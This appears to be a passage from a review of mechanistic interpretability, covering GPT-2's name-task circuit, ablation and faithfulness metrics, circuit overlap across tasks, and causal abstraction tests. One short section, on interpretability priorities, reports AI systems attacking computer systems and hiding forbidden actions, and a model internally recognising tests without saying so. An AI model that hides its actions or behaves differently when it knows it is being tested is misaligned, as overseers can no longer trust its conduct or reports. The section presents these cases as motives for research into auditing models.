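| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The values are close to 2.31*p* + 0.99*n*, where *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and *n* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. When both are reversed, GPT-2 prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". Ablating the S-inhibition heads could have shown only that the task depends on them, whereas this experiment shows that they carry a position signal and a weaker name signal, and that changing these signals can reverse the answer.

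Other claims depend on reading what a head attends to and writes. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. This is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't show what the head copies, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, warn against inferring too much about information flow from attention patterns. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They had less evidence about the duplicate-token and induction heads. These attend to the expected places, even in strings of random tokens, but the team lacked time to check their weights and did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to indicate a position.

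### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole in three ways. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside a circuit C is ablated, and F(M) the average for the whole model. One test is whether the circuit is *faithful*, meaning that F(C) is close to F(M). Their circuit's average was 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing only the first route is faithful. But if we ablate that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still reaches the answer. A *complete* circuit must therefore match the model even when we ablate the same heads in both. For every set of heads K in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).

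The 26 heads passed this test when K was a random set or one whole group. Wang and colleagues then searched for the worst case by adding to K whichever head most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. They found sets whose removal from both produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

*Minimality* requires every head to affect the circuit's performance, at least once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head met this criterion, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its normal value.

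The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, presumably in part because it left out heads that lower the right answer's logit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would look better, even though it omits components the model uses. It did worse on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the gaps were similarly large for both circuits in the worst-case search.

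### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads contributed to the answer in their place. This compensation, which researchers call self-repair, happens while GPT-2 processes a single sentence, without any change to its weights. Monkeys with a silenced LIP needed hundreds of trials to lose their bias.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained part of this compensation by studying head 10.7, one of the negative name movers. If earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. This description accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the task with names, the name movers predict "Mary" and head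 10.7 lowers its logit, so the head has much less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The name movers' output also normally reduces the backup heads' attention to names, so the backup heads attend to names more when that output is missing.

The next table illustrates the arithmetic with invented contributions to the logit difference.

| | Intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
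| Negative name movers | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Backup name movers | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Everything else | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 |

A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that the name movers contribute 0.2, although they directly supply 3.0. Path patching avoids this mistake because it keeps the later heads from reacting. I chose the repair so that the negative heads account for 39% of it, the share McDougall's team measured.

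Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was incomplete and erratic, sometimes restoring almost nothing and sometimes more than the ablation had removed. Possibly 30% of it came from the final rescaling. The model divides the final list by a measure of its size, and removing a head usually reduces that measure, so the remaining contributions have more effect. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout.

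Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether the later heads take over at all. They varied the signal from two name movers gradually, on a scale λ that runs from 1 (normal) through 0 (no preference between the names) to −1 (the signal from the same sentence with the names exchanged). A head that switched on only after a loss should show a flat response followed by a rise. Instead, seven of the ten later heads they tested, including five backup heads, roughly followed a straight line,

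contribution = own + γλ

with γ below zero. If a head has an "own" value of 0.2 and a γ of −0.1, it contributes 0.1 normally, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.3 when the signal is reversed. On this account the heads always work against the name movers, and ablation merely removes what they were working against. The evidence is limited to ten heads in one model for this task, and a gently curved response might fit about as well. Two backup heads showed no measurable response. But whether the heads switch on or were pulling the other way all along, ablating the name movers still understates what they do.

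### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how the experimenters ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with several reasonable alternatives. The score fell when they replaced activity with activity from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every position instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit. It rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and the median went well above 100% in the version they consider closest to the original hypothesis.

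The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a perfect score of 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A good average can therefore hide poor matches on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores on the real sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

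They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that still works must include the components that infer this. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither choice is wrong, but a score of 87% means little unless we know which one the researchers made. Mean ablation also intervenes differently on different sentences. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it pushes head 9.6 outside the range between its two natural values on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

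### Repeating both names

The three-step algorithm yields a prediction that a list of necessary heads would not. If both names appear twice, removing the repeated names leaves no name to output, so GPT-2 should make more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence about the gift. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Errors increased as predicted, but GPT-2 still chose the right name in most of the sentences for which the algorithm has no answer.

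Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences.

| Times the right name appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

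When the prompt repeated both names, the circuit outperformed the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which keeps the routes that carry information about repetition from the second "John" but removes the corresponding routes from the repeated "Mary". The ablation therefore singles out "John" as the name to avoid. In the intact model, some of the same heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

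Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference down to about 77% of the model's, and a search for further heads found none that were necessary. All 26 heads remained in the new circuit. This supports the roles that Wang's team gave the heads, but it also shows that the original circuit lacked connections the model uses when the sentence changes.

### Explaining the model's mistakes

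GPT-2 also makes mistakes on the original kind of sentence, 884 in a sample of 100,000. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. Their score is 0 for a circuit with no heads or connections left and 1 for the full model, so it differs slightly from the original percentage.

| Replacement for the ablated activity | Faithfulness | Same answer when GPT-2 is right | Same answer when GPT-2 is wrong |
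|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activity from another sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants fitted to match the model's output | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

When there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gives the right answer whenever it doesn't repeat GPT-2's mistake. Under mean ablation, it corrects about 85% of the model's errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that the circuit departs from GPT-2 more often on errors than on correct answers, even when the correct answers were equally close. They made this comparison because errors tend to be close calls, which a small omission from the circuit could reverse.

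They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the mistakes. Adding heads at 63 selected positions raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% in a fresh test, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure raised agreement on errors to 41% at most. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20%, so the added heads do more than make the circuit err more often.

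Some of the recovered errors depended on the object being given. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. The circuit then switched to the right name on 107 of 137 errors. Changing "bone" to "snack" can therefore change which name the circuit predicts, even though the three-step algorithm does not use the object.

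### More than a list of parts

Hanna and colleagues defend circuits in the terms neuroscientists use. They write that a single intervention shows only that a part is necessary, whereas a circuit is also sufficient, because it can do the task when everything outside it is ablated. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* likewise presents the 26 heads as a full circuit, described causally. These claims are too strong for this circuit, because the MLPs remain unexplained and the circuit has failed tests of completeness.

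*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is better supported when it describes the task as divided among the heads. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) credits the original study with showing which heads are connected and what information moves between them, and uses that account to design tests for a different method.

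Millière and Buckner, like Bechtel, expect a mechanistic explanation to describe how parts are organised and interact, as well as the parts themselves. The circuit describes some of each, whereas the lesion experiments on the microprocessor running games identified only parts. Patching the S-inhibition heads provided especially good evidence, because the direction in which the model's answer changed depended on the information patched in.

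Doubters can reply that a circuit which corrects a model's mistakes does not explain them, and that its headline score partly reflects the experimenters' choices. Zhang, Geng and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism, but much weaker evidence against the roles assigned to the main groups. When they passed only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors, so the omitted heads were mostly acting through the steps that Wang's team had identified.

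The three-step algorithm is harder to defend as a literal description of GPT-2. It leaves out the object, and it gives no answer when both names are repeated, although GPT-2 usually does. The head-by-head account is more accurate because it includes position signals and heads that reduce support for the right answer. None of these experiments compared the whole algorithm with the network under matching interventions, as causal abstraction requires.

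## Whether ablated circuits are specific to a task and unique

Wang and colleagues ablated all but 26 heads in GPT-2 and tested whether those 26 could pick the right name. This does not show whether GPT-2 needs the same heads for unrelated tasks, or whether a quite different set of parts would have passed the same tests. Researchers can now study both questions on a larger scale, because automated methods take minutes to find circuits that used to take months to find by hand.

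### Necessity and the specificity gap

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task from the GPT-2 study, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model by its influence on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single neurons inside the MLPs (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

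Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so they used two methods that estimate the effect of patching. Both start from a pair of inputs with different answers. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference in a neuron's activity between the two inputs by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. If the activity differs by 3 and the slope is 0.4, the neuron's score is 1.2. Because the slope can change between the two inputs, EAP-IG averages it over several points between them. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same product but calculates the slope with modified rules meant to preserve the total credit as it passes back through the layers.

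Ablating any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set of the same size from outside it, with the same mix of heads and MLPs:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

A second measure, the specificity gap, compares the task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks:

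specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The next table computes both for addition in two invented models.

| Accuracy on addition | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Random set ablated | 75% | 75% |
| Addition circuit ablated | 30% | 30% |
| Each of the other five circuits ablated | 30, 32, 28, 34, 31% | 80, 85, 75, 70, 90% |
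| Necessity | (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5 | (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5 |
| Specificity gap | 60 − 59 = 1 point | 60 − 10 = 50 points |

Measuring only necessity would give the same result for both models. But in the first model, any of the six circuits is as important to addition as the circuit named for addition.

### Nearly the same parts for every task

The real circuits of heads and MLPs mostly resembled the first model, and the circuits of neurons were closer to the second.

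| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (average) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (average, in points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

These figures come from zero ablation. Mean ablation gave slightly larger gaps, 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons, so the contrast between components and neurons doesn't depend on which of the two methods is used.

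The sizes of the circuits help explain the gap of 0.7. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and the top 10% of its components comes to 24. On every task, most of the 24 components EAP-IG selected were MLPs. Any two sets of 24 chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so circuits made up mostly of MLPs could hardly have differed much between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit included all 28 of the model's MLPs. Ablating all of them would probably ruin almost any ability, much as removing GPT-2's later MLPs destroyed its performance on the name task.

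This also makes the necessity score weaker evidence. If all 28 MLPs are in the circuit, none are left for the random set, so that set can't have had the same mix of MLPs and heads as the circuit. Some of the measured necessity for addition may therefore reflect the difference between losing MLPs and losing heads.

RelP chose fewer MLPs, and its circuits overlapped less between tasks. But most of these circuits mattered little, with an average necessity of only 0.11. The gap averaged 5.4 points across the five models, but it was about 13 in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

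Li and Subramani tested whether the task-specific part of a circuit is what remains after subtracting the parts it shares with other circuits. They ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. For the other five tasks, ablating the remaining components damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on their own, or more.

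The two methods also selected different components for their circuits, and changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so it ranges from 0 to 1. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

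These results make it hard to defend the claim "this circuit performs the task" for circuits of whole components. The claim implies that the components do something specific to this task, and that another competent researcher would have found roughly the same ones. For the EAP-IG addition circuit, the evidence supports something closer to "the model needs these components for addition, and about as much for the other tasks we tried". Li and Subramani similarly conclude that editing a component to correct one fact may well disturb other abilities that rely on it.

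However, ablating a whole component also removes all its connections. Two tasks might use the same MLP through different neurons or connections, and the MLP would still count as unspecific in this test. The results for neurons suggest that this happens. Li and Subramani also studied only small models and tasks with short answers, so circuits for different tasks might overlap less in larger models.

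A large specificity gap also doesn't show what a part does. The neuron circuits were specific only relative to five other tasks. The Donkey Kong transistor would have had a large gap too, because Jonas and Kording tried only two other games.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

If two methods find different circuits, one of them might simply be wrong. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue instead that many different circuits can be right at once. They looked for circuits made of connections, or edges, and tested each with all other edges set to zero. (They call a circuit that works under this condition a sheaf.)

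Chen and colleagues' search gives each edge of GPT-2 a score for being switched on, then changes the scores to reduce a total penalty. The penalty is higher if the circuit gets the task wrong, uses many edges, or leaves the rest of the model able to do the task without it. After finding one circuit, they added a further penalty for reusing its edges and searched again.

For the name task, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289, each under 4% of the model. Both chose the right name over the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about twice the roughly 46 edges that random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other standard tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

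A and B are less independent than this suggests. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges outside A, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names. But those remaining edges include 1,193 of B's 1,289. So B can do the task when all other edges are off, but fails when only A's edges are off, including the 96 that A and B share. Either B needs those shared edges, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

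Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core. It could also be evidence for one, since random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge across 20 runs, and these shared 11 despite a penalty for overlap. Those 11 edges alone were still enough to select the right name more than 90% of the time.

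Three of the edges were enough for 86.7%. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, and from there to the output. The head is numbered 10.7, like the one McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the logit of words that have already appeared. The three-edge circuit supplies nothing to the head's queries and keys, so the head presumably attends equally to every earlier word. It would then lower the logit of a name that appears twice by about twice as much as that of a name that appears once, which would be enough to favour "Mary" over "John". In the intact model, however, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. If this reading is correct, the isolated circuit gets the answer by using the head in nearly the opposite way to GPT-2.

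None of the three edges is necessary by itself. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The drop is surprisingly large, because once head 10.7's direct connection to the output is cut, its input from the first MLP can affect the answer only through the few parts that come after the head. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they could not find a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task.

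They found good circuits without the three edges when they split the sentences into two groups by name order, and they conclude that the core looks indispensable only when the two groups are treated as one task. But the split also makes the task much easier. If John is the giver, the right answer is always the first name in sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and always the second in those that begin "When John and Mary". A circuit could score perfectly on either group by always outputting the name in one position, without detecting which name is repeated.

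Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, one of several proofs that circuit explanations need not be unique. If each edge adds a small amount to the final answer, different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total. With contributions of 3, 1, 2 and 2, for example, the first two and the last two both add up to 4. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges, so the number of possible sets is enormous, and a small difference in the total usually won't change which name the model predicts.

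This explains why many circuits can pass the test, but it also suggests that the test is too easy. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if its other predictions are nothing like GPT-2's. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that a stricter test would reduce the variety of circuits that pass. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by only 6% when the search rewarded picking the right name, but by 34% when it rewarded matching GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word.

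Even so, 34% is far from agreement. An older method that removes edges one by one also produced different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads within a layer. The circuits averaged about 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run.

Chen and colleagues still consider the search for circuits valid, but they object to calling the result *the* mechanism. They also argue, correctly, that the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike GPT-2's backup heads. But so is every edge in the model, including those in no circuit. The experiments show that many small sets of edges can do the task in isolation, but they provide much less evidence about which of those sets the intact model relies on.

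### Several mechanisms under one task name

A circuit can also be misleading because the task is really several tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure averages each edge's score over all the examples and returns one circuit, even if the model handles half of the examples one way and half another.

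They first created this situation deliberately, using two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is given text stating that a coin is in box A and a pen is in box B, and must output what box A contains. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition alone, entity binding alone, and an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. The scores below are 1 if a circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a model with every edge ablated.

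| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, but it is mostly the two circuits put together. Of its edges, 15% were in the addition circuit only, 55% in the entity-binding circuit only, and 28% in both. Its high scores on both tasks therefore don't show that the model uses the same method to add numbers and to work out what is in a box.

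The same table helps reconcile this study with Li and Subramani's. Their circuits for different tasks were largely interchangeable when they ablated whole components. In this study, the circuits for two tasks are not interchangeable at all when run without the rest of the model, even though they share a fair number of edges. This suggests that the tasks use many of the same components but connect them differently, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

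Rai and colleagues then looked for hidden mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in the name task, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether the circuit found on one variant also worked on the other. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

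The clearest example involves the order of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first object mentioned scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, even though for a person these would be the same task.

The 86 one-way failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the expected noise as a failure, so a circuit could fail while working fairly well. A circuit for three people may also fail to match one for two people only because it adds something to the simpler mechanism. Entity binding accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence worked in both directions.

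To address this, they estimate which edges matter on each example, group the examples with similar patterns, and find a circuit for each group. On a mixture of the name task and sequence completion in GPT-2, this produced seven groups without using task labels, and none contained examples of both tasks.

Sorting worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, the method put the two variants mostly in separate groups. The resulting circuits clearly divided the work between the variants in four of the seven pairs, whereas random groups produced some division in two. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than dividing the examples at random. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups in advance in these within-task tests. Choosing better tasks is therefore a reasonable reply to the critics, but so far researchers can do it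 automatically only when the mechanisms are very different.

### Smaller parts that people can read

Another reply is that heads and MLPs are too big to isolate individual features. A single MLP contains thousands of neurons, and a network may represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity (superposition). Two unrelated features could therefore share a component.

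Li and Subramani tested this reply in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. Circuits of features were about as specific to a task as circuits of neurons, and they recurred somewhat more across examples. On average, 17% of each example's feature circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for whole components. Circuits made of these smaller parts were therefore specific to a task but not very consistent across its examples.

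But the same small parts may not recur, even when a model follows one rule in every sentence. Suppose a model has a separate feature for every name and always suppresses the repeated name. It would use different features for John and Alice. The name task in Gemma looks something like this. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the sentences did not lower accuracy. Ablating the highest-scoring features for each individual sentence lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name change from sentence to sentence.

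A measure that counts recurring parts can't detect a common rule of this kind. Someone has to notice what the parts have in common, which is possible only if the parts are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that ordinary neurons are mostly readable. Based on preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

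Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

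These findings make it more plausible that a long, changing list of neurons could still describe an intelligible process, but they don't yet describe one. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at "John" as the answer. The results may also depend on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's readings would hold up on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, where an explanation would be most valuable.

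### Working without a complete account

Some researchers think interpretability can be useful without a complete account of a model's mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and began to choose problems for their direct value to AI safety. Anthropic described a similar change a year later.

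For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

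Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do so.

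The change suggests that the team no longer thinks safety work should wait for a full explanation. It doesn't show that circuits are wrong or that nobody will ever find such an explanation, because a team could believe in the long-term project and still decide that monitoring today's models is more pressing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of the tools that make this approach plausible. One language model turns a list of internal activity values into a written description, and a second tries to recover the values from the description alone. The two are trained to make this recovery accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its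 output.

An auditor can act on that discovery without knowing which heads or neurons produced the belief. However, the training rewards descriptions that allow the values to be recovered and does not directly reward true ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. The tool also shares a limit with recordings of LIP in monkeys, because finding that a model represents something does not show that its behaviour depends on it. An auditor would still have to alter the belief and see whether Claude's behaviour changed.

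## Testing a stated algorithm inside a network

Researchers learn more from altering a model's internal state when they have predicted the outcome. Causal abstraction requires an explanation of a network to name an algorithm, map the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, and correctly predict the network's output when an experimenter swaps the activity of those parts between inputs. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score for GPT-2's name task did not test the algorithm they proposed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal abstraction separately from tests of necessity and sufficiency.

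### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two numbers, remember the sum, and then add the third. To claim that the network does the same, a researcher writes down this algorithm and proposes that a part of the network, H, holds the sum of the first two numbers.

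The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which means patching activations and comparing the result with the algorithm's prediction. While the network processes a base input, (1, 2, 3), the researcher replaces H's activity with its activity on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Without the replacement, the answer would be 6. If H holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now carries 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If H holds only the first number, it now carries 4, and the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

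Suppose the researcher had instead set H to zero and counted errors. Assuming that zero activity stands for the number zero, the network would output 3 if H held the sum and 5 if H held the first number. Both answers are wrong, so the error count would be the same in either case, and the difference between the answers would be lost.

A single swap can still be ambiguous. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so several hypotheses predict the same answer. A less regular source input distinguishes between these hypotheses.

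| What H holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 9 | 11 |
| Third number | 9 | 12 |
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 14 |
| Sum of first and third | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 17 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after matching swaps:

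interchange accuracy = pairs with the same output after the swap / all pairs

If the outputs agree for every possible swap of every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the mapping being tested. For larger tasks, researchers estimate agreement from a random sample of swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses scores below full agreement to measure how closely an algorithm fits.

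The score needs a baseline. Suppose H holds only the first number but the researcher claims it holds the sum. The prediction will still be right whenever the base and source have the same second number, which is true of 10% of pairs, so the false claim scores 0.1. On a task with two possible answers, a false claim can easily score around 0.5.

Geiger and colleagues contrast their method with attribution scores, which can show that H is important but not that it combines the first two inputs and leaves out the third. They also applied the method to two language networks that had to judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral to another. One, based on the BERT model, got 88% of a difficult test set right, and parts of it behaved approximately like steps in a logical algorithm for the task. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

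### Searching for the mapping

Researchers still have to find H. They first did this by testing one group of neurons after another, which takes too long in a large network. This method also assumes that each variable has its own neurons, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden neurons:

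h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. A natural guess is that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. To test it, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the base's p with the source's gives "1 and 1", which is true. But making the same replacement with h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the guess fails.

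The network does implement the algorithm, but the variables p and q lie along directions rotated by 20 degrees from the neurons' axes. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals q. If the researcher swaps the first combination and keeps the second, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

Distributed alignment search looks for such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of rotated dimensions that each variable may occupy. A program then swaps the values along those dimensions between many pairs of inputs, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation in small steps to reduce the mismatch. It leaves the network's weights unchanged.

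Geiger's team tried this on a task with four objects. A network had to decide whether the first pair and the second pair had the same relation. AABB counts as "true" because both pairs match, ABCD counts as "true" because neither does, and ABCC counts as "false" because only the second does. The team compared three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The table gives the interchange accuracy in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, and the best result from a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

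| What the algorithm stores before answering | Rotation | Brute-force search |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| What the first object is | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the network behaves as if it stores whether the pairs match, and there is no sign that it stores the first object for later comparison. The second algorithm is hardly a competing explanation, since a network that checks both pairs also checks the first. The team computed the rotation scores on the same data they used to find the rotations, so these scores are somewhat less convincing than scores on new data.

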